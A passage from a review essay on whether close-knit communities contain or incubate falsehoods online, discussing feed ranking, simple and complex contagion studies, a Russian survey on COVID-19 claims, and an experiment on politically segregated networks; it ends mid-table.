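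The view counts are a serious objection to the idea that AI-made falsehoods rarely find an audience. But Full Fact chose these items to illustrate the range of possible effects, so the percentages do not describe AI-made falsehoods in general. Tens of millions of views over 15 months is also modest for a country of nearly 70 million people, since one person may account for many views. Nor does potential for harm measure the harm that occurred. Simon and colleagues could accept all of Full Fact's figures and still ask how many viewers would otherwise have watched a different falsehood.

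### How communities shape the feed

Defenders of the network theories have a good reply to the argument about feeds. Ranking systems usually select which strangers to show each person based on what similar people have liked, shared or watched, so the communities that used to determine exposure through follower ties may now determine it through ranking.

Twitter's 2023 account of its feed describes one way this can happen. The company used the influential accounts that people followed to sort them into about 145,000 overlapping communities, ranging from a few thousand people to hundreds of millions. It then linked each post to the communities whose members liked it. X has since rebuilt its feed, but learning from the behaviour of similar users is still a standard way to make recommendations.

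Suppose Gus, in Eli's group, has liked many of the same posts as Carla, in Ana's. A feed of this kind might show him Ana's story because Carla liked it, although he has no tie to Carla or anyone else in her group. The story can then reach Eli's group through shared taste instead of a social tie. If nobody in Eli's group shares any tastes with anyone in Ana's, the feed is unlikely to show them the story, and it may stay in Ana's group.

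The same process could help a falsehood take hold in a community and then spread beyond it. When members of a close-knit group all like a post within an hour, the ranking system receives a strong signal that similar people will want to see it. The system can then show the post to strangers like them, even if no one passes it along through the group's few outside ties. Choi and colleagues found rumour-sharing communities on Twitter that were defined by shared rumours instead of ties.

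A platform may even have a commercial reason to keep unreliable content inside a community. In an example from Acemoglu and colleagues, engagement peaks if only the sympathetic half of the population sees an article. A feed that maximises engagement would therefore show the article only to that half, even if friendships between the two halves were common.

Operators can exploit feed ranking by faking engagement instead of persuading people. The Malaysian platform that Anthropic disrupted let its users choose how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views on the prime minister's account. Its dashboard showed millions of likes and views for another official, but Anthropic could not verify those figures. If a ranking system counts fake engagement as real, fake accounts can help a story reach a community even if none of its members follow them.

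However, the borders that a feed creates are less dependable than the ones in the blocking-cluster theorem, because a ranking system doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share of posts from their own group, and the company can change the mix overnight. Content that appeals to many groups can also cross these borders easily, which may matter for AI-made falsehoods because so many of them are entertainment.

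The reply therefore defends the idea of community structure more than the usual way of measuring it. Two people with no ties may see nearly the same posts, while two friends may see few of each other's. Recommendations could carry many posts between communities even when only a small share of follower ties connects them, and few posts could cross even when that share is large. Finding out would require records of which posts a platform showed to whom and why, and the platforms hold most of those records.

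## Do falsehoods need repeated exposure to spread?

A close-knit community can keep a falsehood out only if its members do not share it after seeing it from one outsider. The containment view therefore depends heavily on people needing to see a falsehood from several sources before they share it. The evidence suggests that seeing it from more sources makes people more likely to share it, but that many people share it after seeing it from only one.

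### Hashtags that stayed home and hashtags that travelled

In *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013) studied hashtags in a 10% sample of public tweets from a month in spring 2012. The sample included about 122 million English-language tweets with hashtags. They built a network of 595,460 randomly chosen users, linking two users if they followed each other, and used an algorithm to divide it into communities.

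They studied hashtags that had been rare or absent the month before, and looked only at the first 50 tweets containing each one, so that a hashtag's later popularity could not distort the results. For each hashtag they measured how concentrated those tweets were, for example by the share that came from the community using it most. They compared the results with four simulated baselines:

- In the random baseline, everyone is equally likely to adopt a hashtag and ties play no part.
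- In the simple cascade, hashtags pass along ties as a simple contagion.
- In the reinforcement baseline, people respond to repeated exposure as well.
- In the similarity baseline, people prefer hashtags that others in their community have adopted.

Most hashtags were at least as concentrated as the reinforcement and similarity baselines predicted. The few that went viral were much less concentrated, matching the simple cascade's prediction. Early adopters of the viral hashtags had seen them about as few times beforehand as the simple cascade predicted, while adopters of the other hashtags had seen theirs more often.

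The number of communities a hashtag reached early on helped predict its success. When Weng and colleagues tried to pick the top 10% of hashtags by number of users, their picks were right about seven times as often as random guesses and more than three times as often as picks made by the same method without the community data.

These results support containment for the typical hashtag, but that hashtag would have reached few people anyway. Communities seem to have offered the least protection against the content that spread most widely, which matters most if it is false.

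Neither half of the result shows how people decided what to share. Weng and colleagues deliberately count shared tastes as part of complex contagion, so a hashtag about a local school would look like a complex contagion if only local parents cared about it, even if each parent needed to see it only once before sharing it. A viral hashtag could look like a simple contagion even if users did not get it from one another, for example if a television programme prompted viewers in many communities to use it.

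### An experiment with 39 fake accounts

Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, tried to avoid both problems by spreading hashtags themselves. Students in Denmark created 39 Twitter bots that posed as people in the San Francisco area and gained about 25,000 followers in total. When someone followed one bot, the others tried to get that person to follow them too, so many people followed several.

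In November and December 2014, the bots promoted eight hashtags that had never appeared on Twitter before. Each bot wrote two tweets about a hashtag, retweeted the first four tweets containing it, and later retweeted 15 more by accounts outside the group. Most of the hashtags encouraged something harmless, such as getting a flu shot. Only one spread a rumour, which was that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco.

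The researchers did not know which tweets people had seen, so they assumed that a follower saw each one with probability q. (This q is unrelated to the threshold.) In their simple model, every tweet a person sees has the same probability ρ of prompting a retweet, so N tweets prompt one with probability

1 − (1 − ρq)^N

In the complex model, the chance of a retweet depends only on the number of different bots, rising from a low level to a higher one around a soft threshold. This model fitted the data better at every value of q tested, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

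The simple model predicted too few retweets after a handful of exposures and too many after a large number. This would happen if repeated tweets from the same account add little, but it could also happen if some people retweet more readily than others. The keen ones retweet early, and those who have ignored a dozen tweets are unlikely to respond to the next. The researchers also did not randomly assign people to follow one bot or several, and someone who follows back five strangers may retweet more readily than someone who follows back one.

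Even at face value, the experiment shows that additional sources make people more likely to retweet, but not that people need them. In the complex model, some people can retweet after hearing from a single bot, which the blocking-cluster theorem does not allow for anyone inside the cluster. The experiment is also bad news for containment because one team controlled all 39 bots, yet the better-fitting model treats them as separate sources, as the earlier calculation about fake neighbours did.

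### True and false stories of the same size

Most hashtags are not falsehoods, and false stories might spread differently. *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018) reported what looked like evidence that they do. The study traced about 126,000 Twitter cascades of stories that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. The cascades ran from 2006 to 2017 and involved some 3 million people. False stories spread "farther, faster, deeper, and more broadly than the truth". True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades commonly reached between 1,000 and 100,000. False stories also travelled through longer chains of retweets.

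But a cascade that reaches more people will usually have longer chains and more people at each step, whatever the story. *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (Juul and Ugander, 2021) therefore compares false cascades with true ones of the same size, and the differences in shape disappear. Ugander explains in Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news?* that a false story is more likely than a true one to reach 100 people, but among stories that do, the false ones don't appear to spread differently. Videos, pictures, news and petitions still had differently shaped cascades after the same adjustment, so the method can detect differences where they exist.

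A simulated disease shows why matching by size is informative. In the slides for his talk *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, Juul considers outbreaks that infect exactly four people, which each require three infections and four recoveries. Making the disease more infectious changes how common these outbreaks are, but not the order of events or who infects whom, so their mix of shapes stays the same. In his simulations, the shapes matched at different levels of infectiousness only if the same model had produced both sets of outbreaks.

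Juul and Ugander conclude that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms and that false news is simply more infectious. This fits another result from Vosoughi and colleagues, who estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted, after accounting for differences between the accounts that posted them. Juul and Ugander's conclusion leaves open whether true and false stories are both simple contagions or both complex ones.

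Vosoughi and colleagues offer one hint that repetition may matter less for falsehoods than the containment view requires. They compared rumours with the tweets users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days and found that false rumours were more novel than true ones, though they say they cannot show that novelty caused the retweets. If people share a story partly because it is news to their friends, seeing several friends share it first could make them less keen to share it. Wan and colleagues mention this possibility for rumours but do not model it.

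The shapes of these cascades are also partly guesswork. Twitter's data credited every retweet to the original poster, so Vosoughi and colleagues had to infer who passed a story to whom from the timing and who followed whom. In *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024) rebuilt more than 40,000 of the same cascades under other assumptions, such as that people tend to retweet whoever posted most recently or has the most followers. In cascades of about 100 users or more, two reconstructions typically shared less than a fifth of their combined links. Measures of depth and breadth also changed. Juul and Ugander compared true and false stories reconstructed in the same way, so some errors may cancel out, but guessing links from the same few clues could also make different processes look alike.

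### What happens if a few people share after one exposure

The studies above suggest a process between the two pure types of contagion, in which extra sources raise the chance of sharing but one source is sometimes enough. Eckles and colleagues, in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, show how even a very small amount of sharing after one exposure can reverse the classic result about long ties.

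Suppose a million people form a ring in which each has ties to the two nearest people on either side, and everyone shares a story once two of their contacts have. If two adjacent people start sharing it, the story spreads to one more person in each direction per step and reaches everyone in about 500,000 steps. If everyone keeps their ties to the person immediately on each side, but their other ties are replaced with ties to random people anywhere on the ring, the story almost always stops spreading at once, because the next person along usually has only one contact who is sharing it. Centola and Macy described this weakness of long ties.

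Now suppose that people sometimes share after seeing only the person beside them share, with a probability of 5% at each step. The run of sharers then grows by about one person every ten steps. By the time it contains 1,000 people, they have about 2,000 random ties in total, and on average about two distant people are each connected to the run by two of those ties. Each of these people has two sharing neighbours, so they share too and start a new run.

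If n is the number of people and q is now the probability of sharing after one exposure, Eckles and colleagues prove that the story reaches everyone in a time of roughly

√n / q

This formula leaves out a constant and a factor that grows very slowly with n. In the example, it gives 20,000 steps, compared with 500,000 on the original ring. In the paper's simulations of 1,000 people, spread was faster on the network with random ties when q was above about 0.74%.

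They found a similar effect in simulations on real networks, including villages in China, India and Uganda and Facebook friendships at American colleges. Simulated people always shared the story once two neighbours had shared it, and had a 5% chance of sharing it after only one. Replacing a tenth of the ties with random ones made the story spread faster in all five collections of networks. It also made the story spread faster when the chance was only 0.1%, and when people needed half of their neighbours to share instead of a fixed two.

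The ring has no community borders. Eckles and colleagues also note that new ties could be placed to slow a cascade when people share only after a certain fraction of their contacts have, since a tie to someone who is not sharing lowers that fraction. In their main model, sharers stay influential indefinitely, so there is no time limit on a story reaching the rare person who will share after one exposure. A post that drops out of sight within a day may never reach that person.

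### How much reinforcement it takes to favour close-knit groups

Wan and colleagues add this time limit by letting sharers influence others for only T steps. In their model, a person shares with probability p₁ before meeting enough sharers and p₂ afterwards.

The result depends on a trade-off between reaching many people and reaching the same people repeatedly. Suppose everyone has six ties and the model starts with three seeds, one person and two of that person's neighbours. In a random network, the seeds expose 14 other people, once each. In a ring of overlapping circles, they expose only six others, but two of those hear from all three seeds and another two hear from two seeds.

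Now suppose p₁ is 10% and p₂ applies from the third source onwards. The random network gains an average of 1.4 new sharers at the first step. If p₂ is 20%, the clustered network gains only about 1.3, even though the third source is twice as persuasive as the first. If p₂ is 50%, it gains about 1.8. The same trade-off continues after the first step as the story spreads.

On a random network, a story can keep going without reinforcement if each sharer persuades at least one new person on average. For people with k ties, this happens when p₁ is greater than

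p₁* = 1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T)

With ten ties and one step of influence, p₁* is about 11%. If sharers stay influential for five steps, it falls to about 2.3%. With 200 ties and one step, it is 0.5%. On a platform where a typical post reaches hundreds of people, a falsehood could therefore spread as a simple contagion even if nearly everyone who sees it once scrolls past.

The clustered network had a clear advantage only when p₂ was at least 1.9 times p₁. Wan and colleagues say that studies of real peer influence rarely find a ratio above two. In Centola's online experiment, the behaviour did spread further in the clustered networks, but Wan and colleagues think several features of the experiment favoured those networks, including the small number of ties per person and, presumably, the short time for which each person influenced others.

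As the earlier example of 20 members showed, occasional sharing after one exposure also weakens a blocking cluster, although neither paper tests one directly.

### When people follow different rules

Some people may share anything amusing on sight, while others wait until their friends share it. Pinheiro and Vasconcelos (2025), in *Heterogeneous Update Processes Shape Information Cascades in Social Networks*, simulate 1,000 people of both kinds. The simple spreaders copy a randomly chosen neighbour, so they eventually start sharing if any neighbour does. The threshold spreaders wait until more than a set fraction of their neighbours are sharing. People have four ties on average, and each cascade starts from one random person.

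In a random network where threshold spreaders shared a story only after more than a quarter of their neighbours had, cascades took off only when simple spreaders made up more than about 15% of the population. With too few simple spreaders, they are too scattered to pass a story to one another, and the threshold spreaders between them block it. Pinheiro and Vasconcelos report that networks divided into communities also need a critical mass of simple spreaders.

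The more ties people have in a random network, the smaller the share of simple spreaders needed to form a chain across it. By the paper's approximate formula, that share must exceed one divided by the average number of ties, which is 25% with four ties and 5% with 20. The simulated figure of 15% may be below 25% because a threshold spreader with three or fewer ties needs only one sharing neighbour for more than a quarter of its neighbours to be sharing.

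Where the cautious people sit in the network also matters. In networks with hubs (people with far more ties than average), cascades could take off with very few simple spreaders if the two kinds of people were placed at random. But when the cautious people tended to be the hubs, and shared only after half their neighbours had, they could hold cascades back even at only 30% of the population. If those hubs were tied mostly to people with few ties, cascades rarely took off until simple spreaders passed 80% of the population.

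These results restore some support for the containment view. A community can resist a falsehood even if some members share it the first time they see it, provided that those members are few and the most connected members are careful. However, Pinheiro and Vasconcelos suggest that bots can act as simple spreaders, so an operator may be able to supply the critical mass that a community lacks.

### Why sharing records cannot separate the two kinds of contagion

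Counting how many of a person's friends shared a story before that person did can mislead researchers, because a mixture of strict thresholds can look like a simple contagion. Suppose that out of 100 people, ten will share after one friend does, ten need two friends, ten need three and the other 70 will never share. As the friends' posts arrive one by one, 10% of the people share after the first. After the second, ten of the remaining 90 share, or 11%, and after the third, ten of the remaining 80, or 12.5%. A researcher would see a nearly constant chance of sharing per exposure, although every person follows a fixed rule.

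A simple contagion can just as easily look complex. Someone who checks a feed once a day may find that five friends have shared a story since yesterday. If that person then shares it, the record shows five exposures before the decision, even if one would have been enough. Friends also tend to like the same things, so several may share a story because it suits their tastes rather than because they influenced one another.

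A site's layout adds another distortion. In *The Simple Rules of Social Contagion*, Hodas and Lerman (2014) compared responses to repeated exposure on Twitter and on Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. A post's position on the screen strongly affected whether people passed it on. Once they accounted for visibility, the pattern became much simpler, and each additional exposure made sharing more likely. Showing people how many friends had already shared something raised the chance further. Some apparent reinforcement may therefore come from a story being easier to notice, and a platform can increase reinforcement by displaying that count.

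Records also leave out exposure through search, private messages, recommendations and conversation. Even a platform with complete logs would struggle to tell which exposure mattered. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a user who opens one person's reshare and then reshares the original post, which leaves two plausible sources. The assumptions they used to reconstruct cascades also changed which communities an algorithm found in a retweet network. On Twitter, the typical overlap between communities found in the platform's own data and in reconstructed cascades was about 25%, compared with about 80% when they reran the algorithm on the same data. Weng and colleagues avoided this problem by identifying communities from mutual follows, but it affects any study that identifies them from retweets.

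Fitting a curve to a story's total popularity uses even less information. *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data* (Sprague and House, 2017) reports that a complex contagion model often described online fads better than a simple one. The complex model also correctly predicted when the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge would peak and how long it would last. That is an impressive forecast, but a rise and fall in popularity can have many causes, including news coverage and the mixture of thresholds described above.

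Communities can also limit spread when repeated exposure hardly matters. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* describes earlier research on Digg, which found that clustering kept cascades small because repeated exposures had only a marginal effect. Friends of friends kept showing the story to people who had already seen it and decided not to spread it. A story staying inside a community is therefore not evidence that its members needed repeated exposure before they would share it.

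### Sharing is cheap, but belief may not be

Studies may disagree partly because they look at content that takes different amounts of effort to pass on. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examines 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook, ranging from pictures that people reshared with one tap to the Ice Bucket Challenge, which required them to make a video and nominate others by name. Cascades grew more slowly when taking part required more effort, and people were more likely to join when staying out carried a greater social penalty. The challenge that Sprague and House predicted so well required a lot of effort, whereas most false posts take very little to share.

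One-tap sharing of a surprising falsehood is therefore probably close to a simple contagion for a substantial minority of people, though reinforcement still has some effect. Close-knit communities may slow such a falsehood, but they are unlikely to keep it out for long if many bridges connect them to the rest of the network. They should be better at resisting a story that is embarrassing to share, such as one that would make a person look foolish or disloyal to friends.

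Belief could follow a different rule from sharing, because accepting a strange claim may take more persuasion than passing it on. None of the studies in this section measured belief, so they cannot settle the question. In the eight-person network, Eli might forward Dev's post as a joke after seeing it once, but believe it only if two or more friends seemed to take it seriously. Share records would then show the falsehood reaching Eli's group, even if nobody there believed it.

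Easy sharing could also weaken the barrier to belief. If all eight people share the post on sight, Eli will see all four of his or her friends share it. If they are obviously joking, none of them counts as a believer, so Eli won't be persuaded. But if Eli takes every share as an endorsement, sharing, which spreads by simple contagion, provides all the reinforcement that belief needs to spread by complex contagion. A community's ability to block belief may therefore depend on whether its members can tell what a friend means by sharing something.

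### An experiment that could settle the question

A good experiment would randomly vary how many friends a person sees sharing a falsehood. A platform could do this without planting falsehoods by hiding some of the posts friends had already made. Researchers could take users with at least four friends who had shared the same false story and randomly show them none, one, two or four of those posts. Random assignment would make the groups alike on average, so differences in taste between people with many friends who shared the story and people with few would be unlikely to explain the result.

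Another group would see one friend's post four times. Comparing this group with people who saw one post from each of four friends would separate the effect of more sources from the effect of more exposures. The posts would have to appear at similar heights on the screen, without share counts, and the researchers would need to run the same test on true stories. They would record who shared the story, then ask all participants about a week later whether they believed it.

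The groups would have to be large, because the containment view depends on how often people share after seeing one friend do so, and that rate may be very low. By the standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.5% and 1% would require about 4,700 people in each group. If almost nobody shared after one source and many did after three or four, strict thresholds would be a fair description of how people share. If sharing after one source was already common enough for each sharer to get another person to share, communities could do little more than delay the falsehood, however much further sources increased sharing.

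In a second stage, the platform could choose several hundred close-knit groups that a false story had not yet reached and randomly vary how many members saw it from outsiders. If blocking clusters work as the theorem describes, the story should fail to spread in groups where every member stays below the threshold, and take hold in many of the others. If people share after a single exposure, the number of groups the story enters should rise steadily with the number of members who see it, with no sharp change.

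## What divided networks did in surveys and experiments

Two studies come closest to directly testing whether people in divided populations encounter more falsehoods or fewer. One compares towns in Russia, and the other is an experiment comparing small networks that researchers built. In both, people encountered more falsehoods where the population was more divided, which favours the incubation view. But in the experiment, division also shielded people from falsehoods aligned with the opposite political side.

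### Fragmented towns in Russia

*Modularity of Online Social Networks and COVID-19 Misinformation Spreading in Russia* (Pavlenko, 2025) combined an online survey from November 2020 with maps of friendships on VK, Russia's most popular social network. The analysis covers 16,587 people in 166 towns.

For each town, Pavlenko started from up to 18 VK accounts and collected their friends and their friends' friends, which gave an average of about 89,000 accounts and 689,000 ties. An algorithm divided each network into communities. Pavlenko's fragmentation index is the network's modularity divided by the highest value possible for those communities. It ranged from 0.29 to 0.80, which means that ties between communities were 71% as common as expected by chance in the least fragmented town and 20% as common in the most fragmented.

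The survey asked people which of nine statements about COVID-19 they had come across. Pavlenko classed five as false: that the disease does not exist, that the United States developed it, that China developed it, that 5G towers affect immunity to it, and that Bill Gates financed its development. The four true ones were that Russia had developed a vaccine, that its prime minister had caught the virus, that its government was manipulating the official statistics, and that Donald Trump was taking hydroxychloroquine to avoid infection.

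On average, people had come across 46% of the false statements and 53% of the true ones. People in more fragmented towns had come across more of the false statements (P = .04) and fewer of the true ones (P = .006), where P is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if none existed. The estimated difference between the least and most fragmented towns is about 3 percentage points in each case, or one extra false statement and one missing true statement for every seven people. These differences are small, but using VK at all was associated with only 4 points more false statements and 3 points more true ones. The shortfall in true statements matters for any defence that relies on corrections reaching people.

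People also rated how reliable they found the statements they had heard. Those in more fragmented towns had less favourable attitudes to the true statements (P < .001). Their attitudes to the false ones did not differ significantly (P = .55). A large difference is unlikely, because even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, the gap between the least and most fragmented towns would be about 0.35 points on a 20-point scale.

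The scoring complicates both results because statements people had never heard counted as zero. People in fragmented towns had heard fewer true statements, so their totals would be lower even if they trusted the ones they had heard as much as people elsewhere did. A rough calculation from the survey averages suggests that this accounts for about a third of the gap. The scoring could also hide a small increase in belief in false statements. People disbelieved most of the falsehoods they had heard, so hearing more of them would normally make their totals more negative.

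Pavlenko suggests that when a falsehood spreads beyond the group that believes it, outsiders check it and reject it. That would explain why people in fragmented towns had heard more falsehoods but did not believe them more, though the survey included no question about whether anyone had checked.

### What the town comparison leaves open

Pavlenko does not claim that fragmentation caused any of these differences. The analysis adjusts for factors including wages, population, age, education, income, television news and trust in the president, but towns differ in many other ways. For example, a town split between old residents and newcomers might have both a fragmented network and a weak local press.

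The dates do not match either, because Pavlenko collected the networks in February 2023, more than two years after the survey. In between, Russia invaded Ukraine and blocked Facebook and Instagram, which may have changed who used VK. Pavlenko collected further data and found no significant change in fragmentation between 2023 and 2024 (P = .07). But that test covers a shorter and later period, and its result is close to the usual cut-off of .05, so it is weak evidence that the networks were stable after the survey. Pavlenko expects that errors in the index weakened the results, which is likely if the errors are random.

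The index also describes towns rather than individuals, so a respondent in a fragmented town may have friends in many circles. About 38% of the respondents did not use VK. The survey did not ask where people had come across each statement, so some may have heard it on television.

Another limit, more important to the dispute between containment and incubation, is that Pavlenko's model assumes each increase in fragmentation has the same effect. In the two-community simulations described earlier, a falsehood spread through both communities only when bridges were 26% to 48% as common as expected by chance. Some of the Russian towns fall below that range and others above it. If the towns behaved like the simulations, exposure would rise with fragmentation and then fall, and Pavlenko's linear model would average the rise and the fall. The survey therefore can't show whether the most divided towns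 had reached the point at which division starts to protect people.

### An experiment with liberals and conservatives

An experiment can avoid the problem of pre-existing differences by assigning people to networks at random. Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2023) did this in *Network segregation and the propagation of misinformation*, with 1,536 Americans recruited through a crowd-work site in May 2020. They formed 16 networks, each a ring of 48 liberals and 48 conservatives in which everyone had ties to the six nearest people. In eight segregated networks, liberals filled one half of the ring and conservatives the other, so an average of 5.3 of a person's six neighbours shared their politics. In eight integrated networks, the researchers placed people at random, and the average was 3.0.

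The same 32 short messages circulated in every network. Half suited liberals and half suited conservatives, and half of each set of messages were false. The true messages summarised little-known findings from social science, such as a fall in illegal crossings after Israel built a wall on its southern border. The researchers made the false ones by reversing or negating findings. One false message was that cannabis does no damage at all to adolescents' cognitive functions.

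Each message started with one person whose politics it matched, and the system automatically passed it to that person's six neighbours. Those neighbours could share it with all their own neighbours or discard it, and the researchers asked them to share only messages they believed. The experiment lasted eight minutes.

In the segregated networks, a typical false message reached 70.6% of the people whose politics it suited, compared with 35.5% in the integrated ones. People in the two kinds of network were about equally willing to share such a message once they received it (36.5% and 35.8%). The difference came from how many people received it. False messages made up about 25% of all sharing in the segregated networks and 18% in the integrated ones, a difference of 7.2 percentage points. True messages reached more than 90% of people on both sides in either kind of network.

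These figures come from the median message in each network, which limits the influence of a few unusual messages. In their supplement, Stein and colleagues repeat the analysis with averages. Segregation still favours falsehoods, but the difference in exposure falls from 35 points to 22.8, and the difference in false messages' share of all sharing falls from 7.2 points to 3.6.

The supplement also shows that segregation provided some containment. Among people whose politics a false message did not suit, exposure fell from 40.1% in integrated networks to 28.0% in segregated ones. Across both halves of the population, however, typical exposure rose from roughly 38% to roughly 49%. A study that followed only one political group could therefore have concluded that segregation increased exposure or that it reduced it, depending on the group.

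### Why segregation helped the least plausible messages

A divided network can help a falsehood spread even if nobody sees it more than once. Suppose half of the falsehood's natural supporters and a tenth of its opponents would share it on sight, and each sharer reaches three people who have not yet seen it. In an integrated network, where half of those people are opponents, each share leads to an average of 0.9 more, so the message dies out. If the two groups are completely separate, each share leads to an average of 0.3 more among opponents but 1.5 more among supporters, so the message spreads among supporters.

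If 80% of supporters and 50% of opponents would share a more plausible message, each share leads to almost two more in an integrated network and 1.5 more among opponents alone, so the message spreads whether or not the network is segregated. Stein and colleagues found this pattern in the experiment. Segregation increased sharing most for the messages that people were least willing to share and made no detectable difference to the number who shared the most plausible ones.

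This mechanism differs from the one in the threshold models. The researchers let a message reach each person only once and hid how many neighbours had shared it, to keep complex contagion from affecting the results. Nobody could form a blocking cluster by waiting for more sources, so the experiment can't test the containment theorem. It does show that like-minded groups can help a falsehood spread without the reinforcement that Törnberg assumed in his model.

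The integrated and segregated networks also had exactly the same pattern of ties, so each half of the ring was equally close-knit in both. Only the politics of the people in each half differed. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having like-minded neighbours, not of belonging to a close-knit community. The two often go together on real platforms, but a close-knit group of colleagues or relatives may disagree about politics and could stop a partisan falsehood that a like-minded group would pass on.

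How well a mixed group stops false messages depends on who is in it. Segregation raised conservatives' exposure to false messages that fit their politics from 29.6% to 77.6%, and liberals' from 44.1% to 62.0%. In the integrated networks, liberals were better at stopping conservative falsehoods than conservatives were at stopping liberal ones. Stein and colleagues caution that they did not perfectly match the two sides' messages or the strength of their political views, so these differences may not apply to liberals and conservatives in general.

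### How far the experiment applies to real platforms

Falsehoods made up a larger part of what people shared in the segregated networks because they were, on average, harder to spread than true messages. The researchers had used an earlier test to select messages that fit this pattern. On Twitter, however, Vosoughi and colleagues found that people were more likely to retweet falsehoods than true stories. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that their main result depends on falsehoods being harder to spread, but they point out that their broader result does not: segregation helps content that people are reluctant to share, but not content that spreads easily. Segregation would therefore not help spread a falsehood that appealed to both sides.

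The number of ties matters too. In simulations of other networks, Stein and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when people had so many ties that everything spread, or so few that nothing did. In some large, sparse networks the effect reversed, because a message could spread only if it was highly plausible and people's neighbours were like-minded, and true messages were more likely to be plausible. In networks with hubs and an average of eight ties per person, segregation made little difference.

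The largest simulated network had only 384 people. Many platform users have hundreds of ties, which might let even implausible falsehoods spread without segregation. The researchers, however, think real platforms resemble the middle cases, since some content spreads widely on them and most does not. They also expect larger effects on real platforms, where people can see one another's politics and the number of likes. The experiment tested neither expectation.

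According to Linköping University (2025), Keuschnigg now argues that mixing networks and changing feeds would do more against misinformation than trying to change individual behaviour. The experiment supports this for implausible partisan falsehoods, though mixing also exposes more opponents to them. *Realtime user ratings as a strategy for combatting misinformation* (Stein, Frey and van de Rijt, 2023) adds some support. In this second experiment, 4,000 people in 80 communities rated the truth of messages one after another. Seeing earlier ratings helped people in well-mixed communities tell true messages from false ones, but made people in segregated communities judge false messages less accurately.

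### Like-minded clusters on Facebook

Observational studies record what people did on real platforms, but the researchers did not assign people to communities.

For *Echo chambers in the age of misinformation* (2015), Del Vicario, Bessi and colleagues collected posts from 67 public Facebook pages about science or conspiracy theories between 2010 and 2014. They scored each user from −1 (liked only science posts) to 1 (liked only conspiracy posts). They then multiplied the scores of each pair of consecutive sharers, so a positive product means that both leaned the same way. The average product was zero or higher in every cascade, so posts passed mostly between like-minded people.

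The largest science cascades had average scores between 0.5 and 0.8, while the largest conspiracy cascades averaged about 0.25. Two users who each gave 75% of their likes to conspiracy posts would score 0.25 as a pair. The conspiracy stories that spread furthest therefore seem to have passed through less committed users, just as the most successful hashtags in the Twitter data travelled across communities early on.

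The method itself makes some of this agreement likely. The researchers scored people by their likes on the same pages whose posts they tracked, and someone who shares conspiracy posts probably likes them too. They also had no record of people who saw a post and did not share it. If a conspiracy story stayed among conspiracy readers, the data cannot show whether outsiders rejected it or never saw it. Only in the second case would the community's separation from other users have kept the story from spreading.

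The same problem affects the claim in *Misinformation spreading on Facebook* (2017) that a misinformation cascade is roughly the size of the echo chamber. A falsehood could be spreading throughout its community and stopping at the border, or the researchers could have found everyone interested in that kind of story.

Del Vicario and colleagues also followed parodies, such as a claim that aircraft trails contain the active ingredient of Viagra. Regular readers of conspiracy pages often engaged with them, and the largest parody cascade reached 3,945 people. The researchers then modeled the cascades by assuming that people share an item after one exposure if it is close enough to their own opinion. The model matched the average size of the parody cascades (23.4 people in the model and 23.5 in the data) but not the size of the largest ones. Since the researchers chose the model's settings to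 fit the data, the match shows only that reinforcement is not needed to explain the average cascade size.

### Comparing four platforms

Platforms differ in how much they separate people with different views. *The echo chamber effect on social media* (Cinelli, De Francisci Morales and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 100 million posts and interactions from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab, a lightly moderated platform popular with the American right. On Facebook and Twitter, people's views closely matched the average view of those around them. Reddit and Gab each had one dominant community, which leaned left on Reddit and right on Gab.

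In the study, researchers simulated how information would spread on each network, using a simple contagion model in which people eventually lose interest in an item. On Facebook and Twitter, simulated items mostly reached people who shared the views of the person who started them. On Reddit and Gab, the starter's views made no difference to whom the items reached. The simulation included no real falsehoods and treated every item as equally attractive to everyone, so it is not evidence of how falsehoods spread. It shows the likely audience of a message, but not whether that audience would share it.

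The platform comparison is uneven as well. The researchers could estimate the political leaning of at least 90% of the Twitter users, but only 13% to 20% of those on Reddit and Gab. On Twitter, a tie meant that one user followed another, while on Facebook it meant that two users had commented on the same post. Because the topics also differed across platforms, the researchers separately compared news on Facebook and Reddit, and again found more separation on Facebook. Cinelli and colleagues concede that Reddit and Gab may look undivided because each is a single echo chamber.

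### Disagreement about echo chambers

Whether researchers find echo chambers depends partly on how they look for them. *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (Hartmann, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered 129 studies, of which 76 supported the existence or effects of echo chambers, 27 had mixed results and 26 found little or no support. Studies that map who interacts with whom tend to find echo chambers, while studies of everything people read and watch, which usually rely on surveys, tend not to.

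Both can be right, because somebody may retweet only political allies and still hear opposing views on television or at work. Falsehoods can therefore reach a community from outside by many routes, even if it has few bridges on one platform. A retweet map also leaves out posts that people read but don't retweet, so it may show a division between communities that see each other's posts.

Under a strict definition, echo chambers can contain very few users and still strongly affect what circulates. Pratelli, Saracco and Petrocchi (2024), in *Entropy-based detection of Twitter echo chambers*, found only about 0.35% of users in echo chambers in the Italian Twitter debate about COVID-19 vaccination, but those users produced nearly a third of the retweets.

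Another difficulty is that people in echo chambers are more active and more politically engaged than others, so they might share more falsehoods even outside them (Lin, 2019, *Homophily and the Spread of Misinformation Online*).

Experiments that change what people see on a real platform avoid this problem. Hartmann and colleagues describe one that reduced people's exposure to like-minded sources on Facebook during the 2020 US presidential election and found no measurable effect on polarisation in their beliefs or attitudes. This is evidence against strong claims about how echo chambers affect opinions over a few months. It is weaker evidence about exposure to falsehoods, because people can see fewer of them without becoming less polarised.

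### Exposure, sharing, belief and speed

The findings seem to conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. The table shows which of the four outcomes of spread each main study measured.

| Study | Exposure | Sharing | Belief | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlenko | Statements people remembered coming across | No | Ratings of statements they had heard | No |
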